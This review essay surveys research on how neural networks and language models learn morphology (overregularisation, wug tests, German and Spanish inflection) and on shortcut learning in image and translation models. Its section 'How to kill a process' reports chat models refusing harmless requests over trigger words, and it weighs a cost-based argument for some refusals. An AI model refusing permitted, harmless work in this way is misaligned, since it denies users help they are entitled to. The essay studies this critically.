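Kate McCurdy, Sharon Goldwater and Adam Lopez ran this test in 2020. They gave 150 German speakers 24 one-syllable nouns invented by the Marcus team. Half of the nouns rhymed with real words and half sounded unusual. They presented all the nouns as neuter, because gender affects the choice of plural. For comparison, they trained 25 networks of the type Kirov and Cotterell used.

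The speakers used -s more often for the unusual nouns than for the rhyming ones, as the theory of a default predicts, while the networks used it more often for the rhyming ones. The networks also used -e far more often than people did. This was reasonable given their training data, in which -e is the most common plural ending for short neuter nouns. People often chose -(e)n, which is the most common ending overall but rare among short neuter nouns. McCurdy and her colleagues found no correlation between the networks' answers and people's for any ending, and concluded that such networks simply extend the most frequent pattern.

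In 2021 Verna Dankers and colleagues tried a simpler network that reads each word in only one direction and has no attention, which they considered closer to how people process speech. It used -s more often for unusual nouns, as people do, but the difference was not statistically significant. It also used -s very often in general, although few German nouns take it, so frequency alone cannot explain its choices. The researchers traced this to word length. A network that relies on length can produce -s in some of the right places without learning anything like a default.

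In the comparison by Wiemerslage and colleagues, the transformer again matched people most closely. Its probabilities for -s had a rank correlation of 0.71 with German speakers' ratings, and on average it gave -s a higher probability for unusual nouns, as people do. The improvement was mostly limited to ratings. The correlation between its probabilities and the plurals people actually produced averaged only 0.20 across the five patterns, and when it chose a single plural, it still chose -e too often.

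### A child's share of the data

Payne and Kodner (2025), in *Some innate characteristics of neural network models of morphological inflection*, argue that modern networks still have three of the old faults: they generalise poorly when trained on few of a word's forms, they over-irregularise, and they do not follow children's learning curves. Payne and Kodner call these faults "innate" because they have persisted through decades of improvement in other respects. Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating learning trajectories of neural morphology acquisition models*, add that inconsistent training and evaluation explain much of the confusion about how well networks model children's learning.

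The first problem is that the newer networks are trained on more words than a child needs. A poster on the same work, *Some Innate Characteristics of Neural Models of Morphological Inflection*, estimates that a child learns these patterns from 500 to 1,000 different words. Kirov and Cotterell trained their network on about 3,200 verbs, and Dankers and her colleagues used 46,000 noun plurals. The 1986 network, with 420 verbs, was more realistic in this respect than its successors.

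In experiments published in 2023, Kodner and colleagues trained three networks on 100 to 1,000 English verbs or Arabic nouns, or on up to 600 German nouns. They took the English and German words from speech addressed to children. They compared two ways of dividing words between training and testing. The usual way gives every word the same chance of being chosen for training. The other favours frequent words for training, which leaves rarer words for the test. This is closer to how children learn, since they hear common words constantly and have to work out the forms of rare ones.

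The usual method made the networks look better, especially when training sets were small. The table shows how many new words they inflected correctly.

| Learners and training size | Equal chances | Frequent words favoured in training |
|---|---|---|
| All learners, 100 English verbs | 66.3% | 59.5% |
| Transformer, 100 words, all three languages | 14.8% | 7.4% |
| Transformer, 300 words, all three languages | 42.7% | 30.3% |

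Averaged over all training sizes, the gap was only about two percentage points, so sampling alone cannot explain the networks' high scores in earlier studies. The transformer improved most with more data, but it was almost useless when trained on 100 words. Transformers had come closest to people in the tests with thousands of words.

The networks' errors also differed from children's. Children overregularise ("goed") at least ten times as often as they over-irregularise ("wope"), according to a poster by Kodner and colleagues. After training on 1,000 English verbs, one network also overregularised more often than it over-irregularised, but the difference was much smaller. The transformer mostly over-irregularised or made errors that no child would make.

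The difference between the networks' errors and children's was clearer in Arabic. Some Arabic nouns take a plural suffix, and others change their internal vowels and consonant pattern. Children learning Palestinian Arabic go through periods of overusing the feminine suffix, both on masculine nouns that take another suffix and on nouns that should change internally. The networks also added suffixes to nouns that should change internally, but much more often they chose the wrong internal change or made an internal change in a noun that needed only a suffix. Children very rarely make either of the last two errors.

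The networks also did not relapse as children do. In Arabic, they improved steadily as the training set grew. In English, their error rates went up and down without a clear period of overregularisation. Payne and Kodner cite a 2021 study in which Belth and his colleagues trained Kirov and Cotterell's network on a gradually growing vocabulary and also found no relapse.

Kodner and colleagues also overstate their case when they dismiss the switching between "clinged" and "clung" and say that nobody has ever reported such oscillation in children. Marcus and his colleagues found that children used both correct and incorrect forms of the same verb for years, and Marchman had described children's verbs as oscillating in 1988. The better objection is that, unlike some of Adam's, the network's irregular verbs did not get worse together when it mastered "-ed".

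There is also less evidence on errors than on accuracy. Kodner and colleagues trained every network on five random samples, and each network's accuracy typically varied by five or six points between samples. But they classified the errors from only one sample.

### A Spanish pattern that does not carry over

A 2026 study tested for the opposite of over-irregularisation, by asking whether networks extend an irregular pattern at all when they should. In Spanish, some irregular verbs use a special stem for "I" in the ordinary present tense and for every person in the subjunctive, which Spanish uses after expressions of wishing or doubting, for example. "Poner" (to put) is one of them:

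| | Ordinary present | Subjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| I | **pong**o | **pong**a |
| you | pones | **pong**as |
| he or she | pone | **pong**a |

Linguists find this pattern interesting because neither sound nor meaning explains why "pongo" should go with the subjunctive forms. In *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026) trained five transformers to produce a third form of a verb from two others. Each training set contained 232 verbs, of which 10%, 50% or 90% followed the pattern. The 10% condition is closest to real Spanish, where about 7% of verbs follow it.

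The five transformers differed in how they processed grammatical labels such as "second person singular subjunctive". An ordinary transformer numbers every symbol by position, including labels, although a label's position means nothing. Three of the designs gave all labels the same position number, which helped. When 10% of the training verbs followed the pattern, these three got 55 to 58% of the forms of new verbs that followed it right, compared with 37% and 10% for the two ordinary designs. When 90% of the training verbs followed the pattern, all five designs got 88 to 90% of these forms right, but only 24 to 29% of the forms of other verbs. Each network did badly on whichever kind of verb was in the minority, even when that kind was the regular one.

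The researchers then tested the networks on 15 invented verbs that 107 Spanish speakers had inflected in an earlier experiment. Speakers used the special stem in 37% of the "I" forms in the ordinary present and in 27 to 29% of the subjunctive forms. In the 10% condition, the three better networks showed nearly the reverse preference, using it in 79 to 88% of the subjunctive forms and in 4% or fewer of the "I" forms. They had in effect learned the simpler rule "use this stem in the subjunctive", which is right for most of the forms that need the stem but misses the "I" form, the one that makes the pattern unusual. The two ordinary designs used the special stem about half the time everywhere.

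No network behaved like the speakers, but the speakers did not extend the pattern reliably either. The linguists who ran the earlier experiment had taken their results as evidence that the pattern isn't real for Spanish speakers. The invented verbs also switched between consonants in ways no Spanish verb does, as in "bus-" and "but-". Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may have failed because these switches were unfamiliar, and not because they had missed the pattern.

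### Is a child the right standard?

The 1986 network got about two-thirds of English verbs right with the help of hand-picked candidates. Given enough training data, its successors inflect nearly all new regular verbs without such help. The transformer now matches people's ratings of invented English verbs more closely than the rule learner does.

Networks also improved in how they handle frequency. Marcus argued in 1995 that they would always reproduce the distribution of their input instead of finding a productive pattern. Payne (2025), in *Are Neural Networks Good Linguistic Models?*, acknowledges that Marcus had little evidence for this at the time but says that nobody has disproved it since. The strength of the claim depends on whether Marcus meant the frequency of tokens (each occurrence of a verb) or of types (each different verb). Ma and Gao (2022), in *How do we get there?*, trained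 transformers on a set in which irregular verbs made up 92% of the tokens but a minority of the types. The networks still inflected 93 to 98% of new regular verbs correctly. They had extended a pattern that was rare in tokens but common in types, as English-speaking children must also do.

When Ma and Gao instead changed the balance of types, their basic network did worse on new regular verbs as the share of regular types fell. It got 73% of them right with equal numbers of regular and irregular verbs in each pass, and 59% with 48 regular verbs to 129 irregular ones. These networks therefore depend on regular verbs being numerous, though they do not just copy the most frequent form they encounter. Under Yang's Tolerance Principle, children also depend on this, but with a sharp limit instead of a gradual decline. Ma and Gao concluded that their networks fitted human answers too weakly to be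 good cognitive models.

The Spanish study also gives a reason to doubt that the faults are "innate". An earlier study by the same researchers found that an ordinary transformer depended heavily on how common the irregular pattern was. Changing the position numbers of the labels made the networks much less dependent on that frequency, so part of the problem lay in one design rather than in networks generally. Payne and Kodner may be right that no current design learns as children do, but a future design might.

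Kirov and Cotterell also reply, more fundamentally, that a network need not develop like a child to be useful to linguists. It may be enough for it to end up with knowledge comparable to an adult's. They compare networks to laboratory animals, which differ from people but share some properties with them and are easier to experiment on. *Modeling morphological learning* (Elsner, Sims and colleagues, 2019) surveys other uses of sequence-to-sequence networks, such as measuring how predictable a language's word forms are and modelling how languages change. A network could be useful for either purpose even if it never produced errors like "goed" at the stage when children do.

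Whether the reply succeeds depends on what the network is supposed to explain. Kirov and Cotterell's network is a strong counterexample to some critics' claim that no network could learn the past tense properly without a built-in rule, because that claim concerns only the final result. But a network that reaches the right answer by a different route from a child's does not explain the child's errors or their timing, such as why a three-year-old says "goed" after months of saying "went". The amount of data matters for both purposes, because a learner that needs 3,000 verbs cannot show that a child could manage with a few hundred. Even that comparison is not quite fair to the networks, which start from random weights and receive only word forms and grammatical labels, while a child who begins to put "-ed" on verbs already knows the sounds of her language and what many of the verbs mean.

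## 2023 to 2026: word forms in language models

From the 1986 model to the encoder-decoder networks, past-tense models learned to produce a verb's past form from its stem by training on pairs of the two. Children instead hear whole sentences and have to work out for themselves that "ate" belongs with "eat". Their situation is closer to that of a language model, a network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nothing in its training labels "ate" as the past tense of "eat".

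This changes how researchers measure errors. They take two sentences that differ only in the verb form, such as "I ate apples yesterday" and "I eated apples yesterday", and calculate the probability the model gives each one:

p(sentence) = p(piece 1) × p(piece 2 | piece 1) × p(piece 3 | pieces 1 and 2) × …

If the sentence with "eated" is more probable than the one with "ate", the model prefers the overregularised form. This method works even for models too small to follow an instruction, but it leaves out everything else the model might have written. Suppose a model that processes text letter by letter is continuing "John wr". It produces "write" with probability 0.9 and "wrote" with probability 0.1, and after "write" it adds a "d" with probability 0.2. "Writed" then has a probability of 0.18 and is more probable than "wrote", although the model would usually have produced the bare stem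 "write".

### Small models trained on speech to children

Haga, Sugawara and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Overregularization in Children with Small Language Models*, used this method to look for U-shaped learning. Their main training text was about 5 million words of American English from recorded conversations with children. They trained two small GPT-style models, with 11 and 30 million weights, which predict text from left to right. They also trained BabyBERTa, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. For comparison, they trained the models on Wikipedia sentences and on a mixture of Wikipedia and the conversations.

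The test had 1,000 sets of sentences, each with a correct past form and two overregularised ones, such as "wrote", "writed" and "wroted". A verb counted only after both its stem and its past form had appeared in the training text, so the errors were on irregular forms already seen in training.

Overall, the models did badly. At the end of training, the left-to-right models that worked letter by letter preferred the correct form only about half the time, no better than a coin toss. BabyBERTa preferred the overregularised form more than 80% of the time except early in training. The averages hid large differences between classes of verb, shown here for letter-by-letter models trained on speech to children:

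| Verbs | Preference |
|---|---|
| hurt, shut, upset | Correct throughout |
| bring, buy, catch, have, make, teach | U-shaped, then increasingly correct |
| build, bend, spend | Overregularised about 90% of the time at the end |
| Most other classes, including keep, write, sing and speak | Mostly overregularised at the end |

For the "bring" class, the left-to-right model preferred overregularised forms for the first 1,000 training steps, correct forms until about step 2,000, overregularised forms again until about step 4,000, and then gradually the correct ones. Apart from the first stage, this is the textbook sequence for children. Haga and colleagues argued that their model therefore resembled children more closely than Kirov and Cotterell's network, in which only individual verbs had switched back and forth. This reading is generous, because the class has six verbs, the pattern was clear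 only for "have" and "make", and the preferences were still fluctuating at the end of training.

Children do not show the model's lasting preference for forms like "spended"; they get most irregular forms right most of the time. Haga and colleagues suggested that the test may be partly responsible. Many sentences contained no word such as "yesterday" to show that the verb should be in the past tense, and the model may have favoured spellings close to common stems, such as "writed", which is closer to "write" than "wrote" is. This would also explain why "hurt" caused no trouble, since its past form is the same as its stem.

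The effect of frequency was closer to children's than the researchers' summary suggests. They found no strong correlation between a verb's frequency and the models' performance on it, but for the smaller left-to-right model trained on speech to children, the correlation was 0.42. Marcus found a correlation of −0.34 between frequency and errors in children. The measures differ, but the correlations are similar in strength, and in both cases more frequent verbs went with better performance.

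How a model divides text also mattered. Most language models use pieces longer than a letter, and common words are usually single pieces. Many past forms were single pieces too, which hid from the model any spelling they shared with their stems. When Haga and colleagues forced the program to split past forms, the preference for correct forms rose, but only to around 60%.

### Invented words in chat models

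Large models can follow instructions, so researchers can give them a wug test directly. Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues gave one to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, in four languages (*Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs*, 2023). An answer counted as correct if it was among the five most common human answers (in Turkish, only one answer was possible).

In English, GPT-3.5 scored between 58% and 83%, depending on the wording of the prompt. The average person scored 88%, and a simple program that learned changes to prefixes and suffixes from 10,000 examples scored 100%. In German, the model reached 89%, about the human level. Its best scores were 59% in Turkish and 43% in Tamil, although the Tamil speakers agreed with one another only 44% of the time.

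In many of its mistakes, the model used the right ending but replaced the invented verb with a similar real one, which is not overregularisation. For example, it gave "did" as the past tense of "dedo" and "blushed" as the past tense of "blus". Its German plurals came closer to overregularisation. Where people most often chose -e, it used -en 77 times and -s 79 times, the two endings that German speakers most readily extend to new nouns. The encoder-decoder networks of 2020 had made the opposite mistake and used -e too often.

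GPT-3.5's English score is now mainly of historical interest. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people and six models for the plurals of 30 invented nouns in each of four languages. BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, failed almost completely and gave answers such as "tree". The other five models, which included GPT-4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek, did not differ significantly from people overall and outperformed them in English.

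The researchers also asked why the models did worse in some languages than in others. They compared the effect of grammatical complexity, measured by a score, with that of the number of speakers, which they used as a stand-in for the unknown amount of training text.

| Language | Speakers | Complexity score | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.5 billion | 0.29 | 84.8% |
| Spanish | 488 million | 0.41 | 95.7% |
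| Greek | 12 million | 0.49 | 94.8% |
| Catalan | 8 million | 0.42 | 90.9% |

The models did best in Spanish, followed by English, Greek and Catalan. The number of speakers predicted their accuracy better than grammatical complexity did (Akaike information criterion 277.9 against 290.7, where lower is better). But with only four languages, this is weak evidence. The two explanations differ only on whether Greek or Catalan should be hardest, and the models' scores in those two languages did not differ significantly. The complexity score also describes each language's whole grammar, whereas the test covered only plurals. Some of the Catalan errors were failures to adjust the spelling, such as "fronjes" for "fronges", which people also made.

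The invented nouns were real words with a different first consonant, such as "bocket" and "mucumber". They resemble Prasada and Pinker's easy verb "plip" more than their strange one, "ploamph", so high scores on them do not show that a model would inflect a strange word. Both people and models gave "sungi" as the plural of "sungus". The researchers marked it wrong, but "sungi" extends an irregular pattern ("fungi"), so it is closer to over-irregularisation than to overregularisation such as "goed".

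### Stored words or a rule?

A correct plural doesn't show how the model produced it. To investigate this, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, studied nouns that English forms from adjectives with -ity or -ness. Adjectives in -able nearly always take -ity ("availability") and those in -ish take -ness ("selfishness"), but those in -ive and -ous vary. They tested GPT-J because it is one of the few large models whose training text is public, so they could train simpler models on the same words and see which best predicted the suffixes GPT-J used.

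One of these was Albright and Hayes's Minimal Generalization Learner, which applies the most reliable rule that fits. The other, the Generalized Context Model, stores every known word instead of using rules. For each ending, it adds up a new word's similarity to the stored words with that ending, then chooses the ending with the higher total. The researchers trained each model twice, once on types and once on tokens, and tested them on 50 invented adjectives from each class. The table shows how often each model agreed with GPT-J.

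| Adjectives | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Analogy, types | Analogy, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The regular classes did not distinguish between the rule and analogy explanations. On the variable classes, the token-based analogy model matched GPT-J better. For example, most adjectives similar to the invented "pepulative" take -ity, so the rule learner chose -ity. But "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" only 26 times, so the token-based analogy model chose -ness, as GPT-J did. The evidence for analogy is limited, because the token-based analogy model was not significantly better than the token-based rule learner for -ive, and when both models used types, the rule learner did better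 on both variable classes.

GPT-J might still have used a rule for the regular classes, as the dual-route account proposes. To test this, the researchers measured how strongly it preferred nouns that appeared in its training data, such as "selfishness", over alternatives that did not, such as "selfishity". If a rule produces "selfishness" each time, the word's frequency should not affect this preference. But in every class, the preference was stronger for nouns that occurred over 100 times in training than for those that occurred at most ten times.

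Hofmann and colleagues concluded that GPT-J did not use a rule for any of the classes. The frequency effect they found shows that the model stores regular forms, but Pinker's side had accepted since 2002 that people may store regular forms as well as having a rule. Training also rewards a language model for giving frequent words higher probabilities, so a model with both a rule and stored words could show the same effect.

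When 22 English speakers judged the invented adjectives, the type-based analogy model matched their majority choice most often, for 76% of the -ive adjectives and 64% of the -ous ones. GPT-J matched it for 63% and 50%, and the newer GPT-4 for 44% and 40%, which is worse than guessing. The researchers attribute the difference to people generalising from types and the language models from tokens. If this also applies to verbs, the frequent repetition of "went" and "made" should reduce a language model's use of "-ed" more than a child's.

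### Moving a word from "a" to "an"

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, instead looked inside the model. English uses "an" before a vowel sound, whatever the spelling, so speakers say "an hour" but "a university". A model trained on text could memorise which article each word takes or use a property the words share.

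A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. Kim and Lee looked for a direction in this space that separates words taking "a" from words taking "an". They found it using only words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "banana" and "apple", then tested it on exceptions such as "hour". In three models with about one to three billion weights, it classified 41 of 41, 39 of 41 and 49 of 50 exceptions correctly. This result alone doesn't rule out memorisation, because "an hour" was in the models' training data.

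They therefore made up 500 words that had no letters at all, only lists of numbers that statistically resembled those of real words. For each one, they removed whatever lay along the direction *d* and added back an amount α of their choosing:

invented word(α) = the word without its *d* part + α × *d*

They had the models translate a Chinese sentence containing the word, with the English translation already begun as "I saw". As α increased, the models switched from "a" to "an". Nothing else about the word had changed, and the models could not have memorised its article. Similar experiments worked for word forms in Korean, Turkish, Italian and French.

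In ordinary writing, a model must choose the article before it produces the next word. Kim and Lee found that the model's internal state at that point already contained a forecast of the word. Changing the forecast along the same direction reversed 84 to 90% of the article choices at each model's most effective layer.

The models had therefore learned something more general than a list of words, but it is less certain that they had learned about sound. Moving a word along the direction had little consistent effect on the models' answers when the researchers asked whether it began with a vowel sound. The direction may represent "the kind of word that follows *an*", which a model can learn from text without knowing how words are pronounced. Kim and Lee call the behaviour rule-like but do not claim that the models contain a symbolic rule. The experiment also could not show whether a general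 pattern overrides a memorised form, because "an" has no exceptions like "went".

### A generalisation about generalisations

A learner who knows that verbs nearly always have a single past form can give up "goed" after hearing "went" a few times. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, used nouns to test whether small language models acquire such higher-order knowledge. The models learned from artificial sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", in which each noun always went with the same shape word ("mundi") while the colour and texture words varied. The trained models preferred the right shape for familiar nouns 100% of the time, but for new nouns they chose correctly between two shapes only 50 to 52% of the time.

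Cacioli took this as a failure to learn that every noun has a characteristic shape. But the models had no information about the new nouns, so even a learner that knew this rule would have had to guess their shapes. A fairer follow-up test gave the model one sentence saying that a "zull" was "sallo", then asked about zulls. The right shape's average rank improved from 5.65 to 4.28, but it improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The example made "sallo" more likely in general, without linking it to zulls.

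Even this may not show that the models lacked the higher-order generalisation. Because they had never trained on the new nouns, they represented them all almost identically and could barely tell a zull from any other new noun. The models were also tiny, with at most 26 million weights, and their training sentences followed a few fixed templates.

### The missing error rate

None of these studies measured how often a current large model writes "goed" instead of "went". The wug tests use invented words, so they cannot measure this, and Haga and colleagues tested real exceptions only in models far smaller than any chat model. GPT-4 and Grok 3 also have successors, which may behave differently.

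The error rate is probably very low for common verbs, because "went" appears so often in a large model's training data. GPT-J's weaker preference for rare forms suggests that errors are more likely on verbs such as "wring" and "strive". *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) found this pattern in successive generations of models, where small errors can build up. Irregular English forms had declined by 42.7% by the tenth generation. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third, while "went" lasted much longer.

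Frequency may not be the only cause. *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026) trained smaller networks on Japanese past forms and traced 30 to 43% of their remaining errors to one irregular type that made up less than 1% of the data. Removing that type helped the networks generalise more than removing all the irregular verbs did. No one has tested whether large language models have the same weakness. A test would need to count errors on real irregular verbs of different types and frequencies, in sentences that clearly call for the past tense. Repeating the count during training would also show whether a large model ever learns "wrung", switches to "wringed" and later returns to "wrung".

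## 2019 to 2026: shortcuts, literal translations and needless refusals

Programs also learn unintended regularities in tasks unrelated to word endings. An image classifier may recognise cows by the grass they usually stand on, and a translation program may render "kick the bucket" word for word. The training data may include examples that contradict the regularity, as "went" contradicts "goed", or may include nothing that rules it out.

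### Stars, moons and grass

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped many such failures under the name "shortcut learning". A shortcut is a decision rule that works on new data of the same kind as the training data but fails on systematically different data, where the intended rule would still work. Their examples range from image classifiers to agents that pursue the wrong goal.

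In one simple experiment, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network could have sorted the pictures correctly by at least three rules: shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules also worked on new pictures with the same layout, so testing the network on those could not show which rule it had learned. When the researchers moved the stars and moons to other places, the network did no better than guessing, so it must have relied on position.

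The same thing happens with real photographs. Cows usually stand on grass, so a classifier can do well by detecting grass, and then fail on a cow on a beach. One program seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the picture, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

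### A cat with elephant skin

People recognise objects mainly by their shape, and many researchers assumed that image networks did too. In the best-known test of this kind, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these with a program that repaints one image in the style of another. They then asked people, and networks trained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, to choose among 16 categories for each picture. The table shows how often the answer matched the shape, leaving out answers that matched neither shape nor texture.

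| | Answers that matched the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50, trained on repainted photographs | 81% |

For the last row, the researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A network of the same design, trained on these images, relied mostly on shape.

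Training on ordinary ImageNet photographs had done little to make the network use shape. A modified network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects, still included the right label in its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary photographs, but for only 10% of the repainted ones. Texture was therefore a good guide to the category in the original data, and the data did not rule out classifying by texture.

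Later work has made the result less clear. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that the repainting covered the background as well as the object, which gave the networks more texture than shape. People in the original experiment also answered by clicking icons that showed each category's outline, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut each picture into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the shapes of an object's parts. They concluded that these networks rely mainly on local shape.

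The comparison is not quite even, because by the study's own measures a filter of nearly the same strength left about half of the texture, while the shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. This does not affect the comparison between networks and people, since both received the same pictures. People kept 76% of their accuracy on the shuffled pictures, and the network kept 28%. A ResNet-50 with a modern training procedure kept 62%, so much of the weakness came from how the network was trained rather than from its design.

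Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, objected instead that the usual score hides how well a network recognises either cue. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. When networks trained on ImageNet could choose from all their labels, they named the shape in only 4% of the original pictures on average, and the texture in 21%. People also disagreed with one another about many of the textures. The apparent preference for texture may therefore be partly due to pictures whose shapes were hard to make out.

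Researchers still use tests of this kind. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks mostly go by texture when shape and texture conflict, and that adding language to their training shifts them towards shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that prompts could shift the answers of models that combine images with text towards shape or texture, with little effect on accuracy. "Texture bias" is now a doubtful name for what the 2018 networks learned, but they did learn something narrower than what people use.

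### How to kill a process

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests and help with the rest. A model can fit many of the training examples by learning to decline requests that contain alarming words. A model that learned this rule would also decline "How do I kill a Python process?", a harmless question about stopping a computer program.

*XSTest* (2023) tested models on safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. Several leading models of the time refused a substantial number of them. *XSTest* attributed this to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models were too sensitive to particular words. One version of Meta's Llama 2 explained how to "blow up" a balloon, while another replied that the question was not meaningful. Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request, affected these needless refusals but did not reliably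 prevent them. These results do not show how often current models refuse such requests.

A needless refusal does not always mean that a model has learned the wrong rule. Suppose that a request is harmful with probability *p*, that answering a harmful request has a cost H, and that refusing a harmless one has a cost R. Refusing is the better choice when

pH > (1 − p)R, that is, when p > R ÷ (H + R)

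If helping with a harmful request is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, a model should refuse whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1%, and most of the requests it refuses near that limit will be harmless. A developer might accept those refusals, but the same reasoning doesn't justify refusing to explain how to kill a computer process or blow up a balloon, because the chance of harm is close to zero.

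It is harder to tell whether the training data ruled out the shortcut. A language model was probably trained on thousands of pages about killing processes, so it has the information to interpret the question. But those pages do not show a chat model answering or refusing requests. If the safety training paired "kill" only with refusals, nothing in it contradicted the rule "refuse requests to kill". If it also included harmless uses, the model learned the rule despite counterexamples. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without each model's training data.

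### Planting exceptions in an artificial language

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by putting the exceptions into the data themselves. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues did this in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), probably the closest experimental analogue of "goed". They invented a language of commands that change strings of symbols. The language is compositional, meaning that the result of a long command follows from its parts. "Echo" repeats the last symbol, so "echo A B C" gives A B C C. "Reverse" turns the string around, so "reverse echo A B C" should give C C B A.

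They then gave four pairs of commands a new meaning whenever the two occurred together. Two of them were:

| Input | Result by the rule | Result in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| reverse echo A B C | C C B A | A B C C |
| echo remove_first A , B C | B C C | A B C |

The commands kept their normal meanings everywhere else. The network never saw the combination in the first input used with its regular meaning, only examples that contradicted it. If it still answered C C B A, it must have extended the regular pattern, just as a child may say "goed" after hearing "went".

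Hupkes and her colleagues trained an LSTM, a transformer and a convolutional network, which builds up its analysis from short stretches of neighbouring symbols. Throughout training, they recorded how often each network's answers to the exceptions followed the rule, were correct, or were neither. They repeated this with exceptions at four frequencies, measured relative to how often the rarer command of the pair occurred.

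| Frequency of exceptions | Use of the rule on exceptions |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | The LSTM and the transformer still applied the rule at the end of training. The convolutional network learned some of the exceptions. |
| 0.05% | All three networks applied the rule early in training. |
| 0.1% | Rule use peaked at 68% for the LSTM, 79% for the convolutional network and 88% for the transformer, then fell. |
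| 0.5% | The networks hardly ever applied the rule. |

The training set contained about 85,000 inputs, so each exception probably had a few dozen examples at 0.1% and a handful at 0.01%. Errors were most common on the rarest exceptions, as with children's irregular verbs. Mathematical models published in 2026 offer a possible explanation for this pattern.

The networks also differed in how they recovered. As the transformer and the convolutional network stopped applying the rule, they began to give the correct answers. The LSTM often stopped applying the rule without learning the exception, and produced strings that fitted neither. It did not have this trouble when exceptions made up 0.5%, so it could learn them from enough examples. Hupkes and colleagues cautioned that other settings might give different results, so these differences may not hold for LSTMs or transformers in general.

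The analogy with children has limits. The networks overgeneralised from the start of training, so their learning lacked the early correct period of a U-shaped curve. The exceptions were also more like "sing/sang" and "ring/rang" than "go/went", because a network could learn them as a small separate rule. In the training data, "reverse echo" always did what "echo" alone would do, whatever string followed it.

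Hupkes and her colleagues took the errors as a clear sign that the networks had captured the underlying rule. Psychologists once drew the same conclusion from "goed", and it needs the same caution here. In training, commands applied to strings of at most five symbols. All three networks handled strings of up to five almost perfectly, but the LSTM's accuracy dropped to zero at six, and the other two soon deteriorated as well. The networks had learned something that covered new combinations of commands but was narrower than the rule the researchers had in mind.

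### Idioms taken literally

The same problem occurs naturally in translation. Translating word by word usually works, because "bucket" means a bucket in most sentences, but it gives the wrong meaning for the idiom "kick the bucket". Each idiom is much rarer than the words in it, so a network has far more evidence for the literal translation of each word.

Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022), in *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, measured how often transformers translate idioms word for word. They had the networks translate about 37,000 English sentences into Dutch, German, Swedish, Danish, French, Italian and Spanish. The sentences contained 1,482 different idioms, some used figuratively and some literally, as in "When I kicked the bucket, it fell over". They counted a translation as word for word if it contained a literal equivalent of a key word such as "bucket", and otherwise as a paraphrase.

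Depending on the language, the networks translated 76 to 82% of the figurative uses word for word, compared with 91 to 95% of the literal ones, so they distinguished between the two, but not nearly enough. Speakers of each language checked a sample and agreed with the automatic label for 74 to 97% of the figurative uses marked as word for word.

These percentages are not error rates. A literal translation is correct when the idiom exists in both languages, as "break the ice" does in German ("das Eis brechen"). A paraphrase can also be wrong, and the researchers did not check whether the paraphrases had the right meaning. It is unclear how many of the idioms appeared in the training texts with a figurative translation. Many probably did, and in those cases the networks were overriding exceptions in their training texts. For rare idioms, the individual words may have been the best evidence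 available.

When the network paraphrased an idiom used figuratively, it processed the words differently than in literal uses. The idiom's words drew more on one another and less on the surrounding sentence, as if the network were treating them as a single unit. The network also relied less on the original noun while producing the paraphrase. It could therefore handle idioms as wholes, but did so too rarely.

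Translation networks do not follow a strict word-by-word rule. In *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language*, Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes (2021) joined two unrelated sentences with "and" and found that changing the first often changed the Dutch translation of the second. Networks trained on 69 million sentence pairs were more consistent than those trained on one million. The networks were thus not compositional enough with ordinary sentences, although they were too compositional with idioms.

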